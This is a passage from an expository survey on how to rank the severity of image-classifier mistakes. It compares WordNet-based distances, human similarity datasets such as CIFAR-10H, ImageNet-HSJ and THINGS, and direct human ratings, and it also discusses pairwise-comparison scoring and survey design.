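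Even so, the matrix was useful for training. On the 0-to-4 scale of reasonableness, raters gave the errors of a classifier trained with it an average of 1.74, compared with 1.73 for a classifier trained with people's own class-level ratings and 0.74 for an ordinary classifier. This is a good result for a matrix that cost nothing. However, it doesn't show that each entry in the matrix is accurate, since a rough matrix may be enough to discourage the worst errors.

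### Giving more weight to the top of the tree

Path similarity counts the step from "object" to "animal" the same as the step from "dog" to "beagle", which seems wrong. *I AM GOING MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposes a remedy as part of its maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition, which compares two classifiers by finding the pictures on which their answers differ the most and asking people which answers are right. To measure how different two labels are, the paper gives each edge a weight proportional to 2^−l, where l is the level of the edge's upper node, so the weights halve with each step down. The distance between two labels is the sum of the weights along the shortest path.

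In the small tree, with the top node at level 0, the distance from "truck" to "frog" is ½ + 1 + 1 + ½ = 3. The distance from "beagle" to "robin" is ⅛ + ¼ + ½ + ½ + ¼ = 1.625. With these weights, "truck" and "frog" are farther apart than "beagle" and "robin", which corrects the order given by path similarity.

With this halving, an error with an LCA nearer the top always counts as worse, and the length of the path matters only when the LCAs are at the same level. If the LCA of two classes is at level l, the path between them has an edge of weight 2^−l on each side of the LCA, so the distance is at least 2 × 2^−l. However long the path is, the distance stays below 4 × 2^−l, which is the minimum for an LCA one level higher.

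This leads to odd results when some branches have more levels than others. In the small tree, labelling a truck "car" has a distance of 1, because "vehicle" is near the top. Labelling a beagle "cat" has a distance of 0.625, because "mammal" is one level lower. Few people would consider the truck error worse.

Wang and colleagues describe their distance as well aligned with human cognition, but they give little evidence for this. In their example, a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart, while a drake (a male duck) and an American coot are 0.0037 apart. They write that internal tests with people confirmed that the two birds are closer in meaning, but they report no figures. Most people would probably agree, but that supports only the order of these two pairs. It does not show that one distance should be 23 times the other or that the rest of the table is right.

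Wang and colleagues tested the competition as a whole, and it ranked eleven classifiers in much the same order as their ordinary accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.89. People judged only whether each picture contained the objects the classifiers had named, so this result does not test the distance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance does not yet fully reflect how people understand labels. It may still be good enough for finding pictures on which two classifiers disagree drastically.

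### Where the tree and people disagree

LCA height produces many ties. Bertinetto and colleagues' tree has 184,528 pairs of classes, and LCA height can give them at most 13 different values. The ties make egregious errors especially hard to pick out, because all errors that cross between the main branches get similar scores. Deng and colleagues show six absurd errors by an ordinary classifier, including a whipsnake labelled "sundial", a pug labelled "mohair" and a boater (a straw hat) labelled "barred owl". Five of the six have a score of 16. The other, a shipwreck labelled "iceberg", has a score of 17, although it is arguably the easiest to understand, since both are large objects in the sea.

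Path similarity breaks some of these ties, but often arbitrarily. In the small tree, "cat" is five edges from "truck" and "frog" is four. Labelling a truck "cat" therefore counts as a worse error than labelling it "frog" only because the tree has an extra level for mammals.

WordNet covers some subjects in much more detail than others. *The LLM Bottleneck* (Tan, Qing and Gong, 2025) uses two trees from ImageNet's part of WordNet, one of 397 animals with 11 levels and one of 491 artefacts with only 7. The extra levels presumably reflect how thoroughly zoologists have classified animals, not how different animals seem to most people. LCA height therefore tends to exaggerate the severity of confusions between animals. The halving weights have the opposite bias, as the truck and beagle example shows.

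Many things also belong in more than one place in the hierarchy. A knife is a tool and can be a weapon. If the pruned tree keeps only the path through "tool", labelling a knife "gun" will look like a strange mistake. Deng and colleagues mention that WordNet puts tuna the food under "food" and tuna the fish under "fish", so the two are far apart. In one of their examples, labelling a pug "puppy" gets a penalty of 5, while labelling a coffee cup "soup bowl" gets 3, even though the pug may well be a puppy, which would make the label correct. WordNet similarly does not treat a kitten as a kind of cat, or a tulip as a kind of flower.

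A deeper problem is that people don't think in most of the tree's categories. In the tree that Tan and colleagues use, the path from "animal" to "indigo bunting" runs through "vertebrate", "bird", "oscine" and "cardinal". Most people looking at an indigo bunting would just say "bird". In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch called categories like "bird" basic-level categories, the most general categories whose members still have many features in common. Birds have wings, feathers and beaks, but animals in general share much less.

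Later work by Pierre Jolicoeur and others found that the name people naturally use also depends on how typical the example is. People call a robin a bird but a penguin a penguin. They also sometimes go by appearance rather than biology, and tend to call a rhea, a large flightless bird from South America, an ostrich because it looks like one.

This suggests that severity may rise sharply at one point on the way up the tree. If the right and wrong labels share an everyday name, as with two kinds of sparrow, many users may hardly notice the error. If the everyday names differ, as with "bird" and "fish", the error is obvious. None of the four measures includes such a jump, but a builder could add one by giving extra weight to the edges just above the everyday names. This weighting would need testing, because the naming research measured what people call things, not how much they mind a wrong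 name.

Hierarchies of scenes can also group categories in ways that don't suit users. In *Predicting User Annoyance Using Visual Attributes*, Christie, Parkash and colleagues discuss the hierarchy of SUN, a large collection of pictures of places. It puts conference halls and corridors under "workplace", and auditoriums under "cultural". A conference hall is therefore closer to a corridor than to an auditorium by any distance in this tree. But someone searching for pictures of conference halls would probably prefer auditoriums to corridors, because auditoriums also have a stage and rows of seats. Christie and colleagues expect users to have this preference but don't present it as a measurement, though it is hard to disagree with. They add that some classes, such as the identities of celebrities, have no good hierarchy.

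Researchers still use such trees to measure severity. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes class descriptions to help a classifier that matches pictures with text. On SUN-324, a set of scene images, the method made slightly more errors with a severity of 4 than a rival method. If the tree has auditoriums in the wrong place, such a small difference may not matter to users.

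### WordNet distance and an expert panel

There is one direct comparison between WordNet distance and human judgement of real errors. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), a panel of five reviewers examined all 378 remaining mistakes of a very accurate ImageNet classifier and sorted them by type. An error was "fine-grained" if the classifier confused two similar kinds of thing, such as two breeds of dog. Other types included spurious correlations, in which the classifier seemed to have relied on the surroundings.

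The researchers then measured how far apart the true and predicted classes were in WordNet. Classes at a distance of 1 share a parent, and classes at a distance of 2 share a grandparent. At a distance of 1, 80.9% of the errors were fine-grained, compared with 54.3% at a distance of 3. Distance in the tree is therefore some indication of which errors involve similar things.

Distance in the hierarchy is a weak guide to individual errors, though. More than half of the errors at a distance of 3 were still confusions between similar things, so a rule that classed errors as egregious from distance 3 upwards would misjudge most errors at that distance. At a distance of 1, nearly a fifth of the errors were of some other type. The panel also judged a confusion between a goblet and a vase to be fine-grained, although the two are 4 apart in WordNet.

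The comparison also does not show whether WordNet distance predicts severity, because "fine-grained" describes the type of error, not its severity. The panel rated severity separately, as major (obviously wrong to someone who knows the classes) or minor, and some fine-grained errors must have been major. Including cases where the true object had no class of its own, 78.3% of the errors were fine-grained, but only 59.3% of all errors were minor. At least 19% of all errors, or about a quarter of the fine-grained ones, were therefore both fine-grained and major.

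This makes sense if "similar" and "easy to confuse" are different things. Vasudevan and colleagues give the example of a wall clock labelled "sundial". Both tell the time, so the error is fine-grained, but hardly anyone would mistake one for the other. A more useful test would compare WordNet distance directly with the major and minor ratings, which Vasudevan and colleagues have released. It would cover only the errors that one very good classifier still makes, and these include few of the most egregious ones.

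### Repairing the tree with language models

Some of WordNet's faults are simple mistakes, and language models can help to find them. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to go through their trees, then checked the problems it found against Wikipedia. WordNet had the indigo bunting under "finch", although it belongs to the cardinal family. It had "tusker", an informal word for an elephant, directly under "mammal", far from the proper entry for elephants. It also listed "musical instrument" beside "instrument" rather than below it. They moved or deleted the affected nodes.

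These repairs make the tree describe the world more accurately, but they may not bring it closer to people's judgements. Moving the indigo bunting from the finches to the cardinals is biologically correct, but someone who sees a small bird with a finch's beak may find "finch" the more understandable answer.

Tan and colleagues' tests also raise a question about the middle of the tree. They showed models a picture and asked them to choose the right category from four options at each level. GPT-4o chose the right artefact for 86% of the pictures, but the right category at every level for only 28%. For ImageNet's animals, which have more levels, the figures were 86% and 68%. Tan and colleagues conclude that open-source models do badly because they lack knowledge of taxonomies, but they caution against extending this conclusion to GPT-4o.

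For artefacts, another explanation is that categories such as "device", "instrument" and "mechanism" overlap so much that the questions are unclear. People might also struggle to say which of these a stapler belongs to. Asking people the same questions would show how much of the problem comes from the tree.

Builders could also ask a language model for a whole new hierarchy, or for similarities between classes without any tree. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) offers some evidence on the second approach. It used a language model's internal representations of concepts to predict people's similarity judgements about everyday objects. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, while the human ceiling, estimated from how often people agree with one another, was 67.7%. The model failed most often when people had relied on colour, followed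 by texture and shape. Shared colour, texture and shape make many of an image classifier's errors understandable, so a similarity table built only from what a language model learned from text is likely to rate confusions between things that merely look alike as worse than people would.

No one seems to have tested a repaired or newly generated hierarchy against people's ratings of errors. A small test would not be expensive. A builder could pick a few dozen errors that the old and new trees rank most differently, and ask people which of the two orders is more sensible.

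## Ranking errors from human similarity judgements

Researchers can directly measure which things people consider alike, instead of using a label hierarchy as a substitute. They can record which classes people mix up when labelling pictures, or ask people which of several pictures are most alike. Neither kind of data includes people's judgements of a classifier's errors, so a severity matrix built from either assumes that people find an error more acceptable when the true and predicted classes are more alike.

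### Classes that people mix up

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The researchers paid 2,571 people online $1.50 each to label 200 images apiece. Participants clicked one of the ten class names around each image, as quickly and accurately as they could. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. That left 511,400 labels, or about 51 per image.

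The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, which was part of their appeal, because people make so few errors on sharp photographs of distinct objects that a few dozen labels per image would reveal very little. But the data therefore show what people confuse in very poor pictures, which may not be a good guide for a classifier that works with sharp ones.

Olmo and colleagues turned the labels into a matrix by averaging over the images in each class. The entry for true class i and label j is the share of labels on images of class i that name class j. Each class has 1,000 images and about 51,140 labels, so if 1,023 of the labels on cat images were "dog", the entry for true class cat and label "dog" would be 2%. A larger entry means a more common confusion, so this is a similarity matrix. It can be asymmetric, unlike distances in a tree, because people may label cats as dogs more often than the reverse.

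Most entries in the matrix are close to zero because people usually choose the right label. If five of the 51,140 labels for one class are "frog" and ten are "ship", the difference could easily be chance, and some of those labels may be misclicks. The matrix can separate common confusions from rare ones, but it is a poor basis for ranking the rare ones, which presumably include nearly all the egregious errors.

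Averaging by class also loses information. Peterson and colleagues further trained several classifiers on either the class averages or each image's own distribution of labels, then tested how well they predicted people's labels for other images. VGG, an older type of classifier, had a cross-entropy of 0.42 with class averages and 0.34 with image-level labels (lower is better). About 30% of the images accounted for most of the human uncertainty, so averaging over all truck pictures mixes many clear pictures with a few ambiguous ones.

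### Choosing two pictures out of eight

Labelling is harder to use when there are 1,000 classes to choose from and the pictures are clear. *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020) collected similarity judgements from people rather than labels. Its dataset, ImageNet-HSJ, covers the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of 1,000 classes.

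Each trial shows nine pictures in a grid, with the query picture in the centre. From the other eight, the participant chooses the picture most similar to the query, then the second most similar. In one example, the query showed beer bottles, and the participant chose a plastic water bottle first and a moka pot second. Each trial yields 13 comparisons, because the first choice is ranked above seven other pictures and the second choice above the remaining six.

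Each session had 50 trials, was meant to take ten minutes and paid about $8 an hour. Four trials were catch trials, in which one of the eight pictures was a mirror image of the query. Participants scored 1 for choosing the mirror image first, 0.5 for choosing it second and 0 for missing it. The average score determined the weight of the session's answers in later calculations. Roads and Love discarded sessions with an average below 0.5 and barred anyone who averaged 0.875 or less from doing another. They ended up with 384,277 judged trials from 5,572 people, which at those rates would have cost roughly $10,000.

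There are more than 10³⁶ possible trials, and most of them would be a waste of money. If the query is a fire engine and the choices include a banana, a squid and a pretzel, people will choose more or less at random. Roads and Love therefore used the answers they already had to decide which trials to run next. They worked in rounds:

1. They fitted a map to the answers so far, with each image as a point and similar images close together. The map also recorded how uncertain each image's position was.
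2. They drew 828 images to serve as queries, favouring images with uncertain positions that had not often been queries before.
3. For each query, they put together 10,000 candidate trials from its 500 nearest neighbours on the map. They kept the three trials that they expected to reduce the uncertainty most.
4. They added 828 checking trials, each with two pictures from the query's neighbourhood and six from elsewhere.
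5. They collected people's answers and started again.

The checking trials guarded against images getting stuck in the wrong part of the map. If a picture of a squid had landed among the fire engines by accident, people would not choose the fire engines as similar to it, and their choices would move it somewhere better.

This procedure is efficient, but most of its trials use pictures that the map already places close together. The answers are more informative about whether a beagle is more like a basset hound or a poodle than about whether it is more like a spoon or a truck. They therefore give a severity matrix more information about mild errors than about egregious ones.

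### From choices to distances

The map is a psychological embedding, a set of points fitted so that the distances between them reproduce people's similarity judgements. A formula connects the distances to the choices. If d is the distance between the query q and another picture r, their similarity is

s(q, r) = exp(−10 · d)

and the probability that people choose picture r first is its similarity to the query divided by the sum of the similarities of all the pictures on offer. For the second choice, the same rule applies to the pictures that are left.

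Here is an example with three pictures instead of eight:

| Picture | Distance from query | Similarity | Probability of being first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.607 | 59% |
| B | 0.10 | 0.368 | 36% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.050 | 5% |

The similarities add up to 1.024, so the probability that someone chooses A first is 0.607/1.024, or about 59%. If they have already chosen A, the probability that they choose B next is 0.368/(0.368 + 0.050), or 88%. The probability of choosing A and then B is therefore 0.59 × 0.88, or about 52%.

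Fitting the map means moving the points until the choices people made become as probable as possible, with a mild penalty that keeps the points from spreading too far. The 10 in the formula only sets the unit of distance, since a map twice as large with a 5 instead would give the same probabilities. The odds between two pictures depend only on the difference between their distances. A picture that is 0.05 closer than another is 1.65 times as likely to be the first choice (e^0.5), whether the two distances are 0.05 and 0.10 or 0.55 and 0.60. The gaps on this scale therefore measure the odds of choosing one picture over another, but a gap twice as large need not make an error twice as bad.

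The map for all 50,000 images was not yet stable. When Roads and Love compared two maps fitted to the same answers, the rank correlation between the two maps' similarities was only 0.62. It was 0.81 for a smaller set of 1,000 images, one per class, which had about 25 trials per image compared with about eight for the full set. Refitting the full map could therefore change where many pairs of images rank.

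### From image distances to a class matrix

The map gives a distance for every pair of images, while a severity matrix needs one number for every pair of classes. Two ImageNet classes with 50 images each have 2,500 distances between them. A simple way to combine these is to convert each distance to a similarity and take the average:

S(i, j) = average of exp(−10 · d(x, y)) over all images x in class i and y in class j

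The severity of the error is then 1 − S(i, j). Two different pictures of a beagle are also some distance apart, so the formula would give a correct label a severity above zero. The diagonal therefore has to be set to zero separately.

The similarity between two classes depends on whether one averages over image pairs before or after converting distances to similarities. Suppose there are only two pairs of images, at distances of 0.05 and 0.55. Their similarities are 0.607 and 0.004, which average 0.305, but their average distance of 0.30 converts to a similarity of only 0.050. Averaging the similarities makes two classes count as alike if some of their images are, whereas averaging the distances describes a typical pair. Classifiers probably make many of their errors on lookalikes, which is a reason to average the similarities. It would be sensible to do both and look at the errors that change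 rank.

Either way, averaging over 2,500 pairs should cancel out some of the instability in the full map. The alternative is to skip the averaging and use the more stable map of 1,000 images. But for that map, Roads and Love picked the image in each class that the classifier VGG19 was most likely to get right. These images are unusually clear examples, and people may find them less alike than the images that classifiers get wrong.

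### Finding the odd one out

For the THINGS data, people saw three objects and picked the one least like the others. Hebart, Contier and colleagues released 4.70 million of these judgements by 12,340 people in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (2023). The judgements cover 1,854 kinds of object, with one picture for each, so there is no need to average over images. If a classifier's classes are among the 1,854, a builder can look up each pair directly.

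The simplest similarity score for a pair of objects is the share of trials containing both in which people picked the third object as the odd one out. *From photos to sketches* used this measure for its own odd-one-out data. If a truck and a car appear together in eight trials and people pick the third object in seven, the score is 0.875. Random choices would give an average score of 1/3.

The objects form about 1.06 billion possible trios and 1.7 million pairs, so 4.70 million judgements cover each pair only about eight times. With so few, a single answer can change a pair's score by more than a tenth. Hebart and colleagues addressed this by fitting an embedding with 66 dimensions, many of which have an obvious meaning, such as how colourful an object is or whether it is related to animals. An earlier embedding, fitted to 1.46 million judgements, had 49 dimensions. Some of the new dimensions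 are narrower versions of the old ones, such as "dessert" in place of "food".

Interpretable dimensions could help someone build a severity matrix, because they show why two objects count as similar. Confusing two objects may be less excusable when they share a colour than when they share a shape, and the builder could then give colour less weight. These weights would have to come from people's ratings of errors, since the odd-one-out choices contain no information about blame.

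The embedding predicted 64.1% of the choices in held-out trials. The human ceiling was about 68%, so a better embedding could gain little. But when the same person saw a trio again, they gave the same answer 86% of the time. That figure may be too high, because the repeat came only 16 to 20 trials later and people could have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the disagreement is probably between people who each have a fairly stable view. A single matrix for everyone cannot capture these differences, however much data it is fitted to.

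### Agreement on broad and fine comparisons

People also agree much more about some comparisons than others. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) introduced Levels, a set of odd-one-out judgements from 473 people. Some trios contained very different things, some contained things from the same category, and some tested the boundary between two classes.

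The researchers compared people's answers with those of several computer vision models, before and after training the models to imitate human similarity judgements. Choosing at random would match people's answers 33% of the time.

| Type of trio | Agreement between people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different things | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
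| Things in one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary between classes | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

Some of the models score higher than people because of how the comparison works. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that they measured human agreement by checking each person's answer against the majority of the others. If 60% of people pick the same object, a model that always picks it will usually match the majority, while individual people will match it only about 60% of the time.

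The gap between the first and third rows is the most important result for ranking errors. People largely agree about which things belong to the same class, but much less about which of several very different things are closest. Deciding whether calling a truck a frog is worse than calling it a cake requires the second kind of judgement. Similarity data can therefore show fairly reliably which errors are mild, but the order of the egregious ones will partly depend on who took part.

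The second column shows the risk of replacing human data with distances between pictures inside the classifier itself, even though that would be cheaper. An ordinary image classifier has the lowest score for very different things, 36.1%, which is barely better than chance. It placed pictures of lizards close to some pictures of plants and fruit because they had a similar texture, colour or background. A severity matrix built from its distances could rate a lizard labelled as a fruit as a mild error.

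Roads and Love found a similar problem with the older classifiers they tested. The best of them got 75.2% of the comparisons in the full ImageNet-HSJ data right, against 80.7% for the embedding. The embedding had an unfair advantage, since it was fitted to the same answers. However, the newer, more accurate classifiers were no closer to people's judgements than the older ones, so a builder cannot rely on a more accurate classifier to match those judgements better.

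To improve their models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the distances in one large model to match people's choices in the THINGS data. The adjusted model reached 61.7% on THINGS, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used this model to label about ten million new trios of ImageNet pictures and trained other models on those labels. The trained models are public, so builders can use them to get distances for pictures that no participant compared.

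### Language models as a cheap substitute

Asking a language model which things are alike costs far less than asking thousands of people. The text-only language model from the section on hierarchies predicted 52.4% of people's choices, which is well above chance but below the 64.1% that Hebart and colleagues reached by fitting an embedding to human choices.

Models that take images as input should have an advantage, since people judge similarity by colour and shape as well as meaning. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested two of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Levels trios. Both did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models had done before training on human similarity judgements, but substantially worse than the models trained on those judgements. Both Gemini models date from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

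A language model could match people's odd-one-out choices perfectly and still produce a bad severity matrix if people don't use similarity to judge how bad an error is. It may therefore be better to ask the model about severity directly, as a later section discusses.

### Similar in what way?

People can find the same two things similar or different depending on what they have in mind. Roads and Love give the example of a beer bottle, which is like a packet of cigarettes because shops cannot sell either to children, and like a soda because both are drinks. In an odd-one-out trial, the third object helps to set the context. A truck and a car belong together if the third object is a frog, but the car may be the odd one out if the third object is a delivery van.

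Averaging over many different third objects gives a general-purpose score, but a classifier often works in a narrow setting. If all its classes are vehicles, nearly every error will look mild on a general score. Hebart and colleagues note that their data also allow similarity scores within a single category, such as vehicles or animals. These scores would show more clearly that labelling a truck "bicycle" is a worse error than labelling it "van".

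The instructions also affect which objects people judge to be similar. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (2026) used the odd-one-out task for 190 objects with three sets of instructions. Some participants judged which two objects looked most alike, with prompts about size, colour and shape. Others judged which two had the most similar uses, and a third group judged which two they would be most likely to find together.

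These questions would produce different severity matrices. A slice of bread and a toaster often appear together, but a classifier that calls the bread a toaster has made an odd mistake. An orange and an orange ball have different uses, but most people would understand why a classifier confused them. The question about appearance seems the best of the three for identifying explicable errors, though shared use might matter more to someone searching for a tool that does a particular job.

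The type of task affects people's similarity judgements even without special instructions. *What does perceived similarity measure?* compared eight ways of measuring similarity, including pairwise ratings, sorting pictures into piles and timed visual search, with 100 people for each. The tasks fell into three groups, one of which mainly picked up visual features. Two datasets of "human similarity" can rank the same errors differently, so it is worth checking how each was collected before combining them.

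### Similarity in one direction

The direction of a comparison can also change people's answers. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that most people would rather say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Tversky explained such cases by treating each thing as a set of features:

similarity of a to b = θ · (features they share) − α · (features only a has) − β · (features only b has)

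The weights θ, α and β set how much each group of features counts. If α is larger than β, features found only in the thing being compared count for more than features found only in the thing it is compared to. Suppose a and b share six features, a has one of its own and b has four. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of a to b is 6 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 4.4, but the similarity of b to a is 6 − 3.2 − 0.2 = 2.6.

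A map of points cannot reproduce this asymmetry, because its distances, like those in a tree, are the same in both directions. A severity matrix built from ImageNet-HSJ distances is therefore symmetric, even if the participants' choices were not. The raw choices would be hard to use instead. How often people choose a truck for a car query depends on the other seven pictures, and the selection procedure offered different pictures for different queries.

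The confusion rates from CIFAR-10H have the advantage of keeping the direction of each mistake. But they measure how often people make a mistake in each direction, which does not necessarily show which direction is worse.

### Similar but unacceptable, different but acceptable

Trucks and cars are a useful test of whether people accept errors between similar things. In Olmo and colleagues' matrices, the entry for trucks and cars was higher in the direct ratings and in WordNet than in the confusions. People can usually tell a truck from a car, even in a tiny picture, but they can see why a classifier might confuse the two.

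This is slightly at odds with the finding by Mueller and colleagues that people expect classifiers to fail roughly where people do. People may be more generous when they judge a mistake than when they predict one, which would explain the difference. If so, confusion rates will tend to overstate the severity of errors that people would never make but can easily forgive.

However, part of the difference between the matrices may only be scale. The confusion rates for a class add up to 1 and the correct label accounts for most of that, so even the most common confusion has a low rate, whereas a rater can give several errors the highest rating. "Car" could still rank first among the wrong labels for a truck in both matrices. Comparing the order of the errors within each row would therefore be a fairer test than comparing the sizes of the entries.

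The order of the errors could also differ. In a 32-pixel image, a distant bird can look a lot like an airplane, so the confusions might make calling it an airplane seem like a mild error. People who think of birds in general, or who see a sharp photograph, may find the same error absurd.

People also very much want a classifier to distinguish some things that are similar. An edible mushroom and a deadly one can look almost identical, and the resemblance makes the error dangerous. Conversely, people can accept an error between classes that have nothing in common. Olmo and colleagues show a picture of a television with a person on the screen, which one of their classifiers labelled "boy". A boy and a television are far apart on any similarity scale, but the label is easy to understand for anyone who has seen the picture.

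On average, similarity seems to be good enough to help a classifier avoid the worst errors. In the human ratings reported in the section on hierarchies, the classifier trained on confusions scored 1.80, more than twice the ordinary classifier's score. It also scored slightly higher than the classifiers trained on WordNet and on direct ratings, but with 60 errors each, the differences between these three are too small to show which source is best. Payments came to about $3,900 for the confusions and $100 for the direct ratings.

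## Asking people how bad an error is

The most direct way to learn how severe an error seems to people is to describe it to them and ask. Unlike people who sort pictures by similarity, these raters know that a classifier has made a mistake. But their answers depend on the wording and order of the questions, and filling a severity matrix takes many answers.

### Two collections of ratings

For CIFAR-10, Olmo and colleagues recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people did small tasks for pay. They accepted only workers with a high reputation and added two questions with trivial answers to catch scripts and random clicking. Each worker answered ten main questions, one per true class. Each question showed 36 pictures of the class in a 6 by 6 grid, and the worker rated from 0 to 4 how reasonable it would be to give that class each of the other nine labels, with 4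 meaning "Highly Reasonable (Explicable)". The average score for each pair of true class and other label became an entry in a similarity matrix.

The task took ten minutes on average and paid $2. That leaves less than seven seconds for each of the 90 ratings, which is enough for a first impression but not for thinking through an error's possible consequences.

Olmo and colleagues count 460 human labels in this collection, but 50 workers giving 90 ratings each would produce 4,500. Perhaps the filter questions removed four workers and they counted each ten-question survey as ten labels (46 × 10 = 460), but this is a guess. The method needed about 114 times fewer answers than the 511,400 labels in CIFAR-10H if the total was 4,500, or about 1,100 times fewer if it was 460.

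In 2014 Christie and colleagues asked workers on the same website to imagine searching for pictures of one class and getting pictures of another, and to rate their annoyance from 1 ("Not annoyed at all") to 5 ("Very annoyed"). The classes were 60 public figures and 80 types of scene. Ten workers rated each pair of public figures and five rated each pair of scenes. That makes 17,700 ratings of public figures and 15,800 of scenes if workers imagined searching for only one of the two classes in each pair, and twice as many if they rated each pair both ways.

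The standard errors of the averages were 0.38 for public figures and 0.57 for scenes. A standard error is how much an average would typically vary if other workers had rated the same pair. It equals the spread (standard deviation) of the individual ratings divided by the square root of the number of raters, so the spread was about 1.2 points for public figures (0.38 × √10) and 1.3 for scenes (0.57 × √5). Workers therefore disagreed about equally in both cases, and the scene averages were less precise mainly because each came from 5 workers instead of 10.

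If a different group of five workers rates each of two scene errors, the average ratings have to differ by about 1.6 points, or 40% of the scale, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 50 raters per error and the same spread, half a point would be enough. Five raters per error can therefore separate the most annoying errors from the mildest, but they can't reliably order errors with similar averages. Christie and colleagues used the averages to order 5,000 random pairs of errors as training data for the predictor described in the next section, so some of those orders are probably wrong.

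### Wording the question

"Reasonable" can mean "I might make this mistake myself" or "I can see why a computer would make it". The answer for a truck labelled "car" depends on the reading, because few people would make that mistake but most would understand why a computer did. "Explicable" is a research term that many workers won't know. A clearer question might be: "A computer program looked at a picture of a truck and labelled it 'frog'. How understandable is this mistake?" The answers could run from "completely understandable" to "makes no sense at all".

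Christie and colleagues' question has the advantage of naming a product and a task, but people can still bring in considerations the researchers didn't intend. The study was about what people look like, and a worker who thought about which celebrities had acted together might have answered differently.

Asking for reasons helps catch such misunderstandings. In a pilot, Christie and colleagues asked workers who were looking for a picture of the singer Miley Cyrus whether getting the actor Zac Efron or the actress Scarlett Johansson instead would annoy them more, and why. The workers consistently minded Johansson less, and some explained that she and Cyrus were at least the same gender. Christie and colleagues suggest collecting reasons along with the ratings to learn which features of the pictures people care about.

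### Which of two errors is worse?

The pilot asked people to compare two errors, which many find easier than choosing a number. Comparisons also avoid the problem that one person's 3 may be another person's 4. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns them into scores. It gives each error a severity s and assumes that the probability of someone choosing error A as worse than error B is

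P(A worse than B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

The difference between the two severities is then the logarithm of the odds of choosing A:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(share choosing A / share choosing B)

If 8 of 10 raters judge error A worse than error B, A's severity is ln(8/2), or about 1.39, above B's. If 7 of 10 also judge B worse than a third error, C, then B is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above C, and A is about 2.23 above C. The model then predicts that about 90% of people would judge A worse than C. If only half do, a single scale may not fit these errors, perhaps because people judge A and C on different grounds.

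Ten raters give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 1.39 runs from about −0.2 to 2.9, so B could be the worse error. If all ten choose A, the formula gives an infinite difference. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) turns yes-or-no votes into costs with the same kind of logarithm, and avoids infinities by adding one to each count. An 8–2 vote then gives ln(9/3), or 1.10, and a 10–0 vote gives ln 11, or 2.40. However, a 50–0 vote gives ln 51, or 3.93, so scores are only comparable if the errors have similar numbers of votes.

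A more basic problem is that the model infers the size of a difference from how much people agree about it. If everyone finds "frog" very slightly worse than "cat" as a label for a truck, the vote will be unanimous and the gap will look enormous. The scores also have no natural zero, so they can't show whether even the mildest error is acceptable. Ordinary ratings for a few of the errors would help show how large the gaps are and which errors are acceptable.

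### Anchoring and the order of questions

Anchoring happens when people judge something relative to a number or example they have just seen. A rater who starts with trucks and gives "ship" a 0 has no lower score left for "frog". Someone who starts with "frog" may give "ship" a 2. Other order effects come from practice and boredom, since raters may think harder about the first class than the tenth.

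Showing a few practice errors from both ends of the scale gives all raters a similar starting point, but the examples also anchor their later ratings, so everyone should see the same ones. Shuffling the classes and labels separately for each rater stops order effects from always favouring the same errors. When raters compare two errors, each should appear first in half of the trials. Repeating a few questions near the end shows whether a rater's standards have drifted.

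People can probably compare two errors more easily when both have the same true class, as in "This is a truck. Is 'cat' or 'frog' the worse label?" Christie and colleagues expected people to be more consistent in this case, but did not test it.

However, comparisons within classes cannot show how severe one class's errors are relative to another's. Adding 5 to the severity of every truck error would not change any of the model's predictions for comparisons within the truck row. So a survey that never compares errors from different classes produces ten separate scales for CIFAR-10. Linking them takes at least nine comparisons across classes, and many more are desirable because an error in a single link would shift a whole row.

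Comparing errors only within a true class takes much less work than comparing every pair. The 90 possible errors in CIFAR-10 form 4,005 pairs, but only 360 of these share a true class. Raters could also rank the nine wrong labels for a class, which yields all 36 comparisons for that class from one question. Olmo and colleagues' layout may have encouraged something similar, since workers scored all nine labels for a class in one question.

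### Choosing between whole classifiers

People can also compare two classifiers instead of two errors. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues call this metric elicitation in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018). Their example is a doctor who has some sense of how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. The aim is to use her choices between classifiers to work out how heavily she weighs each kind of error.

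In the simplest version, the doctor values a classifier at

a · TN + (1 − a) · TP

where TP is the share of all patients who have cancer and whom the classifier flags, TN is the share who are healthy and whom it clears, and a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. For a patient with a probability p of cancer, flagging has an expected value of (1 − a)p and clearing has an expected value of a(1 − p). Flagging is at least as good when p is at least a. The doctor's weight is therefore the same number as her preferred threshold for flagging a patient.

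This makes it possible to find the weight by narrowing down the threshold:

1. Take classifiers with thresholds of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and ask the doctor to compare each one with the next.
2. Keep the half of the range that must contain her favourite, given her four answers.
3. Divide the remaining range in the same way and repeat until it is narrow enough.

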